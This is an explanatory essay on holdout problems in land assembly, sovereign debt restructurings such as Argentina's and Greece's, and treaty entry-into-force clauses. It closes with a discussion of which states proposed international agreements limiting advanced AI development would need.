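Suppose ten neighbouring plots are worth $100,000 each to their owners, and a developer could combine them into a site worth $1.5 million after building costs. The developer buys nine for $100,000 each and could resell them for $900,000, so the tenth plot would add $600,000 to the value of what it owns. Since the plot is worth $100,000 to its owner, selling it creates a gain of $500,000. If the developer and the owner split that gain equally, as bargaining models often assume, the owner gets $350,000.

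Now suppose the developer has already demolished the houses on the nine plots, which halves their resale value. The tenth plot then adds $1.05 million, its price rises to $575,000, and the developer makes only $25,000 from the whole project. The first owner had no such leverage, because the developer had spent nothing yet and could still build elsewhere.

In *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*, Brooks and Lutz (2016) looked for this effect in Los Angeles. If nothing obstructed assembly, developers would keep combining plots until doing so brought no extra profit, and a plot would sell for the same price whatever the buyer planned. Brooks and Lutz found that plots bought for assembly sold for 15 to 40 per cent more than other land. An earlier draft, which followed 2.2 million plots over eleven years, had put the premium at 50 to 65 per cent, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

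The draft also found that developers tended to assemble larger plots, although small plots should be the most likely to be combined in a market without obstacles. Developers may have preferred larger plots because they then had to deal with fewer owners.

The premium is an average and does not show which owners received it. In the example where the last owner gets $350,000, the average premium is 25 per cent, but nine owners receive nothing extra and the tenth gets three and a half times what the plot is worth to them. Some of the premium may also compensate owners who did not want to move, or reflect advantages of the chosen plots that were not recorded in the data. But the estimate covers only land that developers managed to assemble, and so excludes projects that holdouts stopped altogether.

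Other evidence on land prices is mixed. If assembly were free, nobody would pay more per square metre for a large plot than for the small ones that make it up. Research cited in *Endogenous Parcel Contiguity and Rent Indeterminacy in a Finite-Household Monocentric City* (2026) finds that unit prices rise with size among small, otherwise similar plots, with some evidence of the same pattern in city centres. But most studies find that larger plots cost less per square metre, which suggests that the cost of subdividing land often matters more than the cost of assembling it.

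### Ways to deal with a stubborn owner

A developer can hide the project. Disney bought land for its Florida resort in the 1960s through companies that did not carry its name, so the owners had no reason to ask for more than the usual price. This works only until somebody guesses who the buyer is. Hiding the project differs from making secret offers, as in Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, where sellers know about the project but not each other's terms, and negotiations break down.

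Another remedy is to buy options. The developer pays each owner a small fee for the right to buy the plot at a fixed price by a certain date, and uses the options only if it obtains all of them. If one owner refuses, the developer loses only the fees. In the example, a developer that held nine options and had demolished no houses would pay the last owner $350,000 instead of $575,000. The price stays above $100,000 because the last owner can still claim part of the gain.

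A developer can sometimes build around the holdout. The American Economic Association describes developers who redrew their plans when a woman would not sell her home, which now has a shopping mall on three sides.

Governments can also force a sale. The US Constitution allows them to take land for public use if they pay just compensation, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that public use could include private redevelopment intended to help the local economy. Compensation usually follows the market price, so owners who value their homes above that price lose the difference. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, compulsory purchase stopped most strategic refusals but saved nothing overall.

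The last remedy is a vote among the owners. In 1999 Singapore changed its law so that owners with 80 per cent of the shares in an apartment building at least ten years old could sell the whole site, even if the others objected. A single owner could no longer hold out for a higher price. The vote also binds people who simply wanted to stay. Such a vote needs a law that defines in advance who can take part, which is easier for one building than for a street of separate houses.

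### Why a creditor refuses a deal that others accept

Suppose a government owes 100 creditors $1 million each but can afford only about $60 million. If everyone accepts 60 cents on the dollar, each creditor gets $600,000. If one refuses and the government pays it in full, the bill rises only to $60.4 million, so each creditor would like to be the one that refuses. But if 40 refuse, the bill rises to $76 million and the deal collapses.

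Such a creditor is strictly a free rider, though people call it a holdout, since the government can make a deal with the other creditors without it. It becomes a true holdout only if the others cannot complete the deal, or collect their money, without it.

Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2021), in *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds*, compiled data on 418 bonds from 23 restructurings between 1994 and 2015. In most of these restructurings, the creditors who refused to take part held less than 10 per cent of the debt between them. When the loss on one bond was 25 percentage points larger than on another, the share of holders who refused was about 9 percentage points higher.

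Creditors also refused more often when a bond was small or was issued under foreign law. It costs less to buy enough of a small bond to block a vote. A government can ask its parliament to change the terms of bonds issued under local law, but it cannot change the law of New York or England.

### Argentina's dispute with its creditors

Argentina defaulted in 2001 on nearly $100 billion of debt. In 2005 it offered creditors new bonds worth on average 74 per cent less than the old ones, by Fang and colleagues' measure. Holders of about three-quarters of the debt accepted. The share rose to 92 per cent when Argentina reopened the offer in 2010 (Makoff 2024, *Argentina's Debt Saga 2001-2016*).

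The remaining creditors included NML Capital, part of the hedge fund group Elliott Management, and another fund, Aurelius. Both specialised in buying defaulted government bonds cheaply and suing for full payment, according to the Bangkok Post's *Argentina pays vulture bondholders to end saga*. For years they won judgments but could not collect, because a state's property is hard to seize. During that time Argentina could pay the creditors who had accepted its offer and ignore the rest.

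In October 2010 Elliott tried a different argument, based on the *pari passu* clause in the old bonds, which promised that they would rank equally with Argentina's other debts. Judge Thomas Griesa in New York ruled that Argentina was breaking this promise by paying its restructured bonds and not the old ones. He ordered it not to pay the restructured bonds unless it also paid the holdouts what it owed them. When the order took effect in June 2014, Argentina still refused to pay the holdouts, so it could no longer pay the restructured bonds either, and it defaulted again.

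The order changed the creditors' position much as the American withdrawal from Kyoto changed Russia's. It made creditors with a small part of the debt indispensable, although their claims had not grown.

Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and wanted Argentina to borrow abroad again. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), his government agreed in February 2016 to pay four of the funds $4.653 billion, about 75 per cent of what they claimed. BNamericas' *Argentina and holdout funds reach agreement* specifies that the 75 per cent applied to full court judgments, including interest, and that Argentina also paid some of the funds' legal costs.

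The Argentine Congress first had to repeal two laws that barred such settlements, according to Fortune (2016). Argentina had passed one of them, the Lock Law, in 2005 to convince creditors that it would never make them a better offer. The funds evidently did not believe this, and they were right, because Congress could repeal the law.

In April Argentina sold $16.5 billion of new bonds, mostly to pay the holdouts. The Taipei Times (2016) reported that the finance ministry expected the payments to total $10.5 billion. NML alone received $2.4 billion, an estimated return of 369 per cent, according to The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga*. Griesa then lifted his order, and Argentina resumed payments on its restructured bonds.

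Holding out was therefore much more profitable than accepting the 2005 offer, but the outcome was far from certain at the time. The funds had litigated for more than a decade, and the argument that finally worked was unusual. A creditor who needed the money, or could not afford lawyers in several countries, might reasonably have accepted in 2005.

### The Greek bonds under foreign law

Greece restructured its debt in March 2012 under two sets of rules. For bonds under Greek law, parliament had just passed an act that let a two-thirds majority, counted across all these bonds together, bind every holder. Holders of 82.5 per cent of these bonds accepted, and the act imposed the new terms on the rest.

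Parliament could not do this for the 42 bonds under foreign law. Thirty-five of them already contained clauses that let a majority of holders change the terms, but the holders of each bond voted separately. Funds bought enough of individual bonds to defeat the vote, and the vote fell short of the threshold on 18 of the 35. Holders of 29 per cent of the foreign-law debt stayed out.

These creditors held €6.4 billion, about 3 per cent of all the debt covered by the offer, and Greece paid them in full and on time. Creditors who took part lost 55 per cent on average. Full payment avoided lawsuits like Argentina's and cost Greece little compared with what it had saved on the other bonds. But Zettelmeyer et al. (2013) warned in *The Greek Debt Restructuring* that treating holdouts so generously would probably make future restructurings in Europe more difficult.

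### Collective action clauses

States have no bankruptcy court that can impose the same terms on all their creditors. Bond contracts therefore include collective action clauses, which let a supermajority of creditors bind the rest to a restructuring. After the debt crises in Argentina and Greece, a working group convened by the US Treasury designed stronger clauses, which the International Monetary Fund endorsed in 2014. The IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025) sets out three ways of voting under them.

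The table gives the thresholds and applies them to a hypothetical country with $1 billion of bonds, the smallest series of which is worth $100 million. (A series is a set of bonds issued on the same terms.)

| Voting procedure | Votes required | Bonds a fund needs to keep the smallest series out |
|---|---|---|
| Series by series | 75% of each series | Just over $25 million |
| Two-limb | Two-thirds of all bonds together, and half of each series | About $50 million |
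| Single-limb | 75% of all bonds together | Just over $250 million |

Defaulted bonds also trade well below face value. At a price of 30 cents on the dollar, blocking the smallest series would cost a fund about $7.5 million under series-by-series voting, while blocking a single-limb vote would cost about $75 million.

A single-limb vote could also let holders of large bonds impose bad terms on holders of small ones. To prevent this, the government must make an offer that applies uniformly to all the creditors whose votes it pools.

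The new clauses usually come with a revised *pari passu* clause, which makes clear that a government may pay its restructured bonds without also paying the holdouts. This removes the argument that Elliott used against Argentina.

### How much the clauses reduce holdouts

Fang and colleagues found that bonds with collective action clauses had final holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than other bonds in the same restructuring. Before the votes, the rates did not differ significantly. The clauses therefore seem to have worked by binding creditors who refused, not by persuading them to accept. They made little difference when creditors' losses were below about 30 per cent, since few creditors refused such offers.

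Most of these clauses provided for series-by-series voting. The main exceptions were the 53 Greek-law bonds to which parliament had added a pooled vote. To compare the three procedures, Fang and colleagues took creditors' actual decisions in three restructurings and calculated how much of the debt each procedure would have brought into the deal.

| Restructuring | No clauses | Series by series | Two-limb | Single-limb |
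|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, 2003 | 91.3% | 93.8% | Close to 100% | 100% |
| Argentina, 2005 | 80.3% | 85.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Greece, 2012 (foreign-law bonds) | 61% | 71% | 73% | 100% if pooled with Greek-law bonds |

The Greek result depends on which bonds are pooled in the vote. Holders of only 61 per cent of the foreign-law debt accepted at first, so a vote limited to those bonds would have failed even under a single-limb clause with a two-thirds threshold.

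The calculation also assumes that creditors would have made the same choices whatever the clause. This seems reasonable for ordinary investors, because holdout rates before the vote were similar with and without clauses. It is more doubtful for specialised funds, which choose bonds where they can expect to block a vote. Single-limb voting might keep such funds away, so its benefit could be larger than the table shows.

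Some economists have argued that the clauses make matters worse. In one model that Fang and colleagues discuss, the clauses raise the reward for a creditor who sues alone. In another, they encourage creditors to leave negotiating to others, which delays a settlement. Final holdout rates contradict the first prediction, at least on average. The second is harder to test, because many things affect how long a restructuring takes.

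### Restructurings since 2020

By June 2025, about 79 per cent of outstanding international government bonds had the stronger clauses, up from about half in 2020. Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Ukraine and Zambia have all used collective action clauses since 2020. In nearly every vote, holders of more than 92 per cent of the bonds agreed. According to the IMF, no country had yet used the single-limb procedure by September 2025. Fang and colleagues suggest that a government's option to use it may be enough to encourage creditors to accept.

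Only one creditor sued during these restructurings. Hamilton Reserve Bank, which held about $250 million of a Sri Lankan bond due in 2022, demanded full payment, and that bond missed its 75 per cent threshold. The bank held about 2 per cent of the bonds that Sri Lanka was restructuring, and the other series went ahead without it. The American, British and French governments supported a pause in the lawsuit, and a New York judge suspended it until the exchange was complete. The lawsuit was still pending in September 2025.

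Changing the payment terms of a commercial loan usually requires every lender's consent. Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia had restructured their bonds by the end of 2024, but in September 2025 each was still negotiating with some of its commercial lenders. The Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable's *6th Cochairs Progress Report* (2026) shows that some commercial creditors had still not settled in April 2026.

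The unanimity rule is probably only part of the reason. Commercial lenders range from Chinese banks to commodity traders, they rarely form committees as bondholders do, and their contracts are usually secret. Many loans also have a single lender, so a majority clause would make no difference.

Ethiopia's case shows that creditors outside the vote can also block a deal. In January 2026 it reached an agreement with the holders of its only international bond, but the committee of governments that had lent to it rejected the terms as too generous compared with their own. A new deal followed in July, and the committee's co-chairs, China and France, did not object, according to the Finance for Development Lab's *Relief for Ethiopian debt relief?*. The bondholders were also unhappy with the deal, although the campaign group Debt Justice says in *Bondholders use threat of UK legal action to limit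 debt relief* that they will still receive up to 17 per cent more than government creditors.

Venezuela will be a harder test. Shen (2026), in *Green Light, Red Tape*, estimates its debts at $150 billion to $200 billion and reports that its interim government formally began restructuring them on 13 May 2026. Bonds make up only about $92 billion of this. The rest includes oil-backed Chinese loans and compensation that tribunals have awarded to companies whose property Venezuela seized. Bondholders' votes cannot bind these other creditors. Some of them have been trying to seize CITGO, an American oil refiner owned by Venezuela's state oil company, but their claims total more than $20 billion and CITGO is worth an estimated $13 billion.

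### How far treaties resemble these markets

Treaties already use one of the developer's remedies, because a government that ratifies before the threshold is met is much like an owner who sells the developer an option to buy. But the last state whose ratification is needed keeps its leverage, just as the last owner can still ask for a higher price.

Debt restructurings also have thresholds. Ukraine's offer required holders of at least 67 per cent of the debt to take part, and Sri Lanka's required 90 per cent. These conditions reassured creditors that they would not be among only a few who accepted. Sri Lanka could proceed without Hamilton Reserve Bank because its threshold was below 100 per cent, whereas the test ban treaty cannot enter into force until every state on its required list has ratified.

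The main difference is that a threshold decides only whether a treaty enters into force, whereas a collective action clause also binds bondholders who voted against the deal. A majority of states cannot bind a state that has not consented, and no parliament has authority over states as the Greek parliament had over holders of Greek-law bonds.

Collective action clauses also rest on consent, because investors accept them when they buy a bond. States could agree in advance to let a majority bind them, but a government that expected to be outvoted could stay out. Borrowers introduced the stronger clauses gradually, as new bonds replaced maturing ones. Treaties do not usually expire, so the test ban treaty still has the entry-into-force clause negotiators wrote in 1996.

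Holdouts also differ in their motives. Creditors such as NML had bought their bonds to make a profit, so some payment would always have satisfied them. Russia behaved somewhat like such a creditor over Kyoto. But no payment by other governments was likely to win over North Korea, or the American senators who considered a test ban dangerous. Some landowners hold out for a higher price, while others are unlikely to sell at any price. The fact that money has settled debt disputes is therefore weak evidence that it would win over holdouts that object to the treaty itself.

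Creditors can also sell their bonds, and the right to refuse a settlement passes to the buyer. Argentina's settlement with its holdouts and Greece's full repayment of its own gave other funds a reason to buy distressed bonds and hold out next time. A state cannot sell its place on the list of states that must ratify the test ban treaty, so paying one holdout state would not attract new ones in this way, though states already on the list might raise their demands.

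Unlike a developer who needs a plot in a particular place, governments can get around a holdout by writing a new treaty that does not require its ratification. How much they lose by doing so depends on why they needed that state. Argentina needed the holdout creditors' agreement only because of a court order, without which it could have kept paying its other creditors. Russia's ratification of Kyoto mattered mainly for meeting the treaty's threshold, because Russia's emissions were already far below its limit. But a test ban without the United States, Russia and China would leave out the states with the largest nuclear arsenals.

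## Comparing treaty clauses: which designs limit holdout power

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it. During 1996 it came close to that number without the United States or Russia, the two signatories with declared stockpiles. According to Koplow, the diplomats negotiating the nuclear test ban anticipated this and wanted to prevent it in their own treaty, so they required particular states to ratify. The United States joined the CWC within a year, four days before it took effect, but has still not ratified the test ban.

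The table compares these two treaties with four others.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | August 1963 | October 1963 | China and France, which have never joined |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | All eligible states, but each can waive this for itself | February 1967 | April 1968, for the first states to waive | Argentina, Brazil and Chile until 1994, Cuba until 2002 |
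| Montreal Protocol | 11, with at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | China and India until the early 1990s |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 | Russia, for some months |
| Comprehensive test ban | All 44 on a list | September 1996 | Not in force | Nine of the 44 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Any 50 | September 2017 | January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

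### The chemical weapons deadline in the US Senate

Hungary deposited the 65th instrument of ratification for the Chemical Weapons Convention on 31 October 1996 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997*, 1996). The convention would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, whatever the remaining governments did. The US Senate approved it on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, and President Clinton deposited the American instrument the next day (Leklem, *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*, 1997). Twelve other states, including China and South Korea, followed before the deadline, bringing the total to 87. So 22 states joined during the 180 days, 13 of them in the last few days.

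The administration had warned senators what the country would lose by missing the date. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997) quotes Secretary of State Madeleine Albright as saying that Americans could not serve as inspectors, the United States would have no seat on the governing board, and its chemical industry would lose $600 million in business a year. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to every senator that the convention would enter into force "with or without the United States", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997).

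Opponents at the Heritage Foundation called the deadline artificial because the United States could ratify at any later time. This was legally correct, but after even a short delay the United States would not yet have been a party when the members' first conference, which would appoint the executive council and the director-general, was due to open on 6 May. A state that deposits its instrument after entry into force becomes a party 30 days later, so an American deposit on 30 April would have taken effect on 30 May.

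The deadline probably did more to force a vote than to create support. The Senate had been due to vote on 12 September 1996, before there was any deadline, and the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*'s estimate at the time was that well over two-thirds of senators were in favour. Its editorial *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force* (1996) describes how Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, sent a last-minute letter setting conditions that nobody could meet, after which the White House asked for a postponement. The journal favoured the treaty, and its estimate may have been optimistic. But if it was roughly right, the treaty already had most of the votes it needed and lacked only a way past Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, who opposed it.

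Senators also gave other reasons. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, said the country would be "marginally better off" in the treaty and that refusing to ratify it would damage the credibility of two presidents. He had obtained a letter from Clinton promising to consider withdrawing if other members abused the treaty's rules on sharing chemical technology and protective equipment. The administration accepted 28 conditions and agreed to merge its arms control agency into the State Department.

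It therefore made most of its concessions to its own Senate, and other governments conceded very little. The 30 countries that coordinate their chemical export controls confirmed that they would keep those controls, which they presumably meant to do anyway.

Some senators wanted to add their own named-state threshold. One proposed condition would have barred the United States from joining until China, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and every state sponsor of terrorism had ratified, and another would have made it wait for Russia. The Senate removed both. North Korea has never joined the convention, so the first condition would still be keeping the United States out. Any legislature can attach a condition like this, however lenient the treaty's own clause is.

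Russia tried to get something in return for ratifying. The Russian government expected to spend $3.3 billion on destroying its stockpile, and the United States had allocated $68 million to help. Biden wrote in his letter that the agreed conditions rejected any Russian attempt to make ratification depend on American aid. Russia could not block the treaty, and it ratified soon after the United States. But it needed the money, and other governments had good reason to provide some because they wanted the weapons destroyed. A counting threshold takes away a state's power to stop a treaty from entering into force, but a state that owns the weapons still has leverage.

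### A nuclear ban without nuclear-armed states

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing or possessing nuclear weapons. By late November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026), 75 states had ratified it and another 26 had only signed. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and none planned to attend the treaty's first review conference, even as an observer. The treaty's scientific advisers counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide and reported that the states owning them had been enlarging their arsenals.

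Because the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, no nuclear power could hold it up. But its entry into force did not put pressure on those powers comparable to what the United States faced in April 1997, just before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. They lost no trade by staying out, and they had little reason to want a seat in a body that aims to abolish their weapons. The United States had also already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, whereas the nuclear-armed states intend to keep their nuclear ones.

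Supporters of the nuclear ban can reply that they wanted to establish a norm, and that waiting for the nuclear powers would have left them with no treaty. This is a reasonable defence of the clause, but it requires accepting that the treaty, at least for now, binds only states that had no nuclear weapons.

### Trade limits in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer. To enter into force, Article 16 required ratification by at least 11 states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the gases in 1986. A single state or bloc could block entry into force only if it consumed more than a third of the total, and smaller consumers could replace one another in meeting the threshold.

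Article 4 required members to ban imports of the gases from non-members within a year of entry into force. The weighted threshold made this ban more effective because the countries imposing it would account for two-thirds of consumption, which closed most of the market to producers outside the treaty. A ban by 11 small countries would have had little effect on those producers. Wagner's finding that trade was the main reason states responded to each other's ratifications fits this explanation.

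One drawback of the weights was that they did not account for the expected growth in developing countries' consumption. These countries consumed little in 1986, so the protocol could start without China and India. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Neither could have blocked the protocol, but like Russia with its chemical weapons, they had leverage because of what they might do if they stayed out.

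Import bans suit ozone-depleting gases because companies trade them across borders. They would do little against nuclear testing, since a test produces nothing to export. Members of a test ban could restrict trade in something else, such as reactor fuel, but they would then have to give up some of their own sales for a purpose unrelated to that trade.

### Individual waivers and short lists

The individual waiver that Koplow proposes for the test ban comes from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America. He cites an account that describes the waiver as a compromise between Brazilian and Mexican negotiators. A state that used the waiver did not have to wait for the rest of the region, or for outside powers to ratify two protocols.

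The waiver allowed the treaty to bind most of the region within eight years. Without it, the treaty would have bound no state for 35 years, until Cuba ratified. Brazil and Chile ratified but did not use the waiver, so they could support the treaty without being bound by it. Argentina signed but did not ratify. The waiver did not bring these three states in any sooner, though their membership was among the most important. It did allow other states to be bound without waiting for them.

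A treaty that requires ratification by named states can still take effect quickly when those states want it. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions everywhere except underground, named only the three governments that had just negotiated it, and they ratified within about two months. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe required ratification by all 22 signatories and still took effect in less than two years.

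The Limited Test Ban Treaty would still not be in force if it had required ratification by the 44 states listed in the comprehensive test ban. Koplow points out that the earlier treaty now has 125 parties, but that China, France, North Korea, Vietnam and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) have never joined. All five are among the 44 listed states.

### When a state is worth naming

Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to its supporters if a certain state joins and 40 if it does not. Suppose also that the state has a 50 per cent chance of joining if the treaty can enter into force without it. The treaty's expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40, or 70. If the clause names the state, so that its ratification is required, the treaty is worth 100 if the state ratifies and nothing if it refuses. Naming the state is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of ratification above 70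 per cent.

If the treaty were worth only 10 without the state, the required chance would fall to 55 per cent, because supporters would lose less by having no treaty. A nuclear ban without nuclear-armed states might be an example. But naming a state makes it more likely to join only if it prefers the full treaty to no treaty, and India apparently did not in 1996. Naming more states also lowers the chance that all of them will ratify.

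A government may consider a treaty that doesn't bind its rival worse than no treaty, as Russia said of a test ban that restrained it but not the United States. This is a good reason for a government to make its own participation conditional on its rival's, but a weaker reason to impose the condition on everyone else, since a waiver like Tlatelolco's would let that government wait while others went ahead.

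### How much the clauses explain

Six treaties are a small sample, and their negotiators chose the clauses with some idea of what would follow. The nuclear ban's negotiators knew that the nuclear powers would stay away, so they wrote a clause that did not require those states to ratify. The Limited Test Ban Treaty could require ratification by three named states because all three were ready to join. A clause's wording may therefore reflect how much support a treaty already has, as well as affecting how quickly it enters into force.

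The two Senate votes allow the closest comparison. They were held two and a half years apart, under the same president and a Republican Senate majority, but the chemical treaty had seven votes more than it needed, while the test ban fell 19 short. The chemical industry's main trade association supported the chemical treaty, and the test ban restricted weapons that the United States meant to keep. A fixed date for entry into force would have made delay more damaging and might have won the test ban a few votes, but it is hard to believe that it would have won the 19 the treaty needed.

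Even people close to the Senate's vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention could misjudge what it meant for the test ban. Parachini (1997), who had chaired a coalition of more than 20 organisations during the chemical weapons debate, drew lessons from it for the test ban in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*. He thought the vote proved that the two parties had a basis for cooperation, but most Republicans voted against the test ban in 1999.

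### Design remedies and their costs

Negotiators can limit holdout power in several ways besides lowering the number of ratifications, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Effect on a holdout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable weights or categories | Other states can make up for its absence | The treaty may start without the state that matters most |
| Individual waiver | Its refusal delays only the states that choose to wait | Early members may face rivals that are not bound |
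| Fallback date or conference | Its veto can expire | States that want the veto may reject the whole text |
| Provisional application | Others can begin without it | Weaker legal force and less urgency about ratifying |
| Penalties for outsiders | It loses something by staying out | Members must enforce the penalties and may lose trade themselves |
| Joint deposit | It need not fear ratifying before its rival | No help if either state does not want the treaty |
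| Payment settled before signature | It agrees a price before the others depend on it | It may take the benefit and never ratify |

Requiring a minimum number of states from a category can achieve some of what a list of required states does. The 1994 agreement that rewrote the Law of the Sea Convention's seabed mining rules needed 40 states to join, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries. This ensured that some wealthy states, which would have to provide much of the money, took part, without requiring any particular one. The agreement entered into force in 1996 without the United States.

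Letting a treaty enter into force without every listed state limits holdout power only if the threshold is low enough. At one stage the United States proposed that the test ban treaty should need ratification by 95 per cent of the listed states. Applied to the final list, that would mean 42 of the 44. Only 35 ratifications are in place, so the treaty would still be seven short.

Provisional application has kept the test ban's monitoring network running. But Koplow notes that some experts opposed going further, because states outside the treaty could use the arrangement as an excuse to delay full entry into force indefinitely. Governments may also tire of paying for a temporary body. By 2007, 42 states had never paid their share of its costs.

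The 1994 seabed agreement also shows the risk of making concessions before a state ratifies. The United States had refused to sign the convention because of its mining rules. As the convention's entry into force approached, the other governments removed limits on production, softened the rules on sharing technology and gave the United States more influence over decisions. The United States signed the agreement and applied it provisionally for four years, but the Senate did not consent to ratification. The United States has still not joined, and the concessions remain in force.

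Limiting a concession to states that have ratified prevents a state from taking the concession and then not ratifying, but a state whose ratification is needed for the treaty to enter into force can still ask for more after everyone has signed.

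## Restraint agreements on AI that would need particular states and companies

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several, mostly because they fear that developers could lose control of a much more capable system. Such a treaty would fail if a state with companies able to build one stayed out, and at present very few states have such companies.

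### Who could defeat a limit by staying out

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones kept up their pace, the Chinese companies would catch up about seven months later.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a similar estimate of six months in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt development until it is safe. They think the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years if China stopped too.

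| State or group | Why it matters | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers | The most advanced work continues, and China has little reason to stop |
| China | Developers a few months behind | It could take the lead within a year |
| Taiwan | Makes most of the world's AI chips | Members could lose track of new chips |
| Other countries with large data centres | Sites and electricity | Developers could train models there if they could get the chips |
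| Most other states | Little capability at present | Little effect for perhaps two years |

Other countries' consent matters less when a few governments control the supply of chips. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the United States announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres there, and none of the five countries had to agree to it.

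This could change quickly. Finke considers a state that is far behind but then acquires enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The fastest a leading data centre has been built so far is about four months.

Companies do not ratify treaties, so each government would have to bind the developers in its own territory. A company could still lobby its legislature against ratification.

### What the published texts require

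The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024), the convention takes effect three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU.

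The convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. Fifteen signatories are members, so no single state is indispensable. For example, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force by themselves.

The delay must therefore have other causes. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points to slow domestic procedures and to governments' caution about the conference of parties that would start work once the convention was in force. It also reports the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's view that signing already improves governments' reputation. The convention, which China has not signed, protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not cap the development of advanced AI.

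MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the estimated amount used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

The draft's articles on governance, amendment and withdrawal do not say how many states must ratify, but Scher and colleagues write that no agreement would be viable without both the United States and China. Taiwan could follow the rules without becoming a party, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

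The two countries would also keep vetoes after entry into force, when a state whose leverage comes only from a threshold would lose it. They would be the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus. Either could block amendments to the agreement or a special inspection of its own sites. Each would still receive all the information the agreement's technical body collected and could use its own intelligence services.

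States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions or, as a last resort, military action. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against outsiders, but would not have to enforce it themselves. The draft thus depends on few states' consent but relies on coercing others, which would be especially dangerous against a state with nuclear weapons.

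Finke assumes that China and NATO members have signed, and asks how the limits should end. If loosening them requires consensus, as under MIRI's draft, a single council member can keep them in place. Finke recommends that a new organisation set the conditions for loosening the limits after a fixed period, and that states be able to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and would also require the withdrawing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

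Other proposals are less specific. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several and notes that the campaign group PauseAI prioritizes the United States and China, then the EU. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament has called for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

To enter into force, the NPT required ratification by Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, plus any 40 other signatories. A similar clause for AI could require ratification by the United States and China, plus a set number of any other signatories.

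### Where the US–China talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the first talks were due in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

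In a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

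These commitments cover how governments use and communicate about AI, but do not cap its development. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

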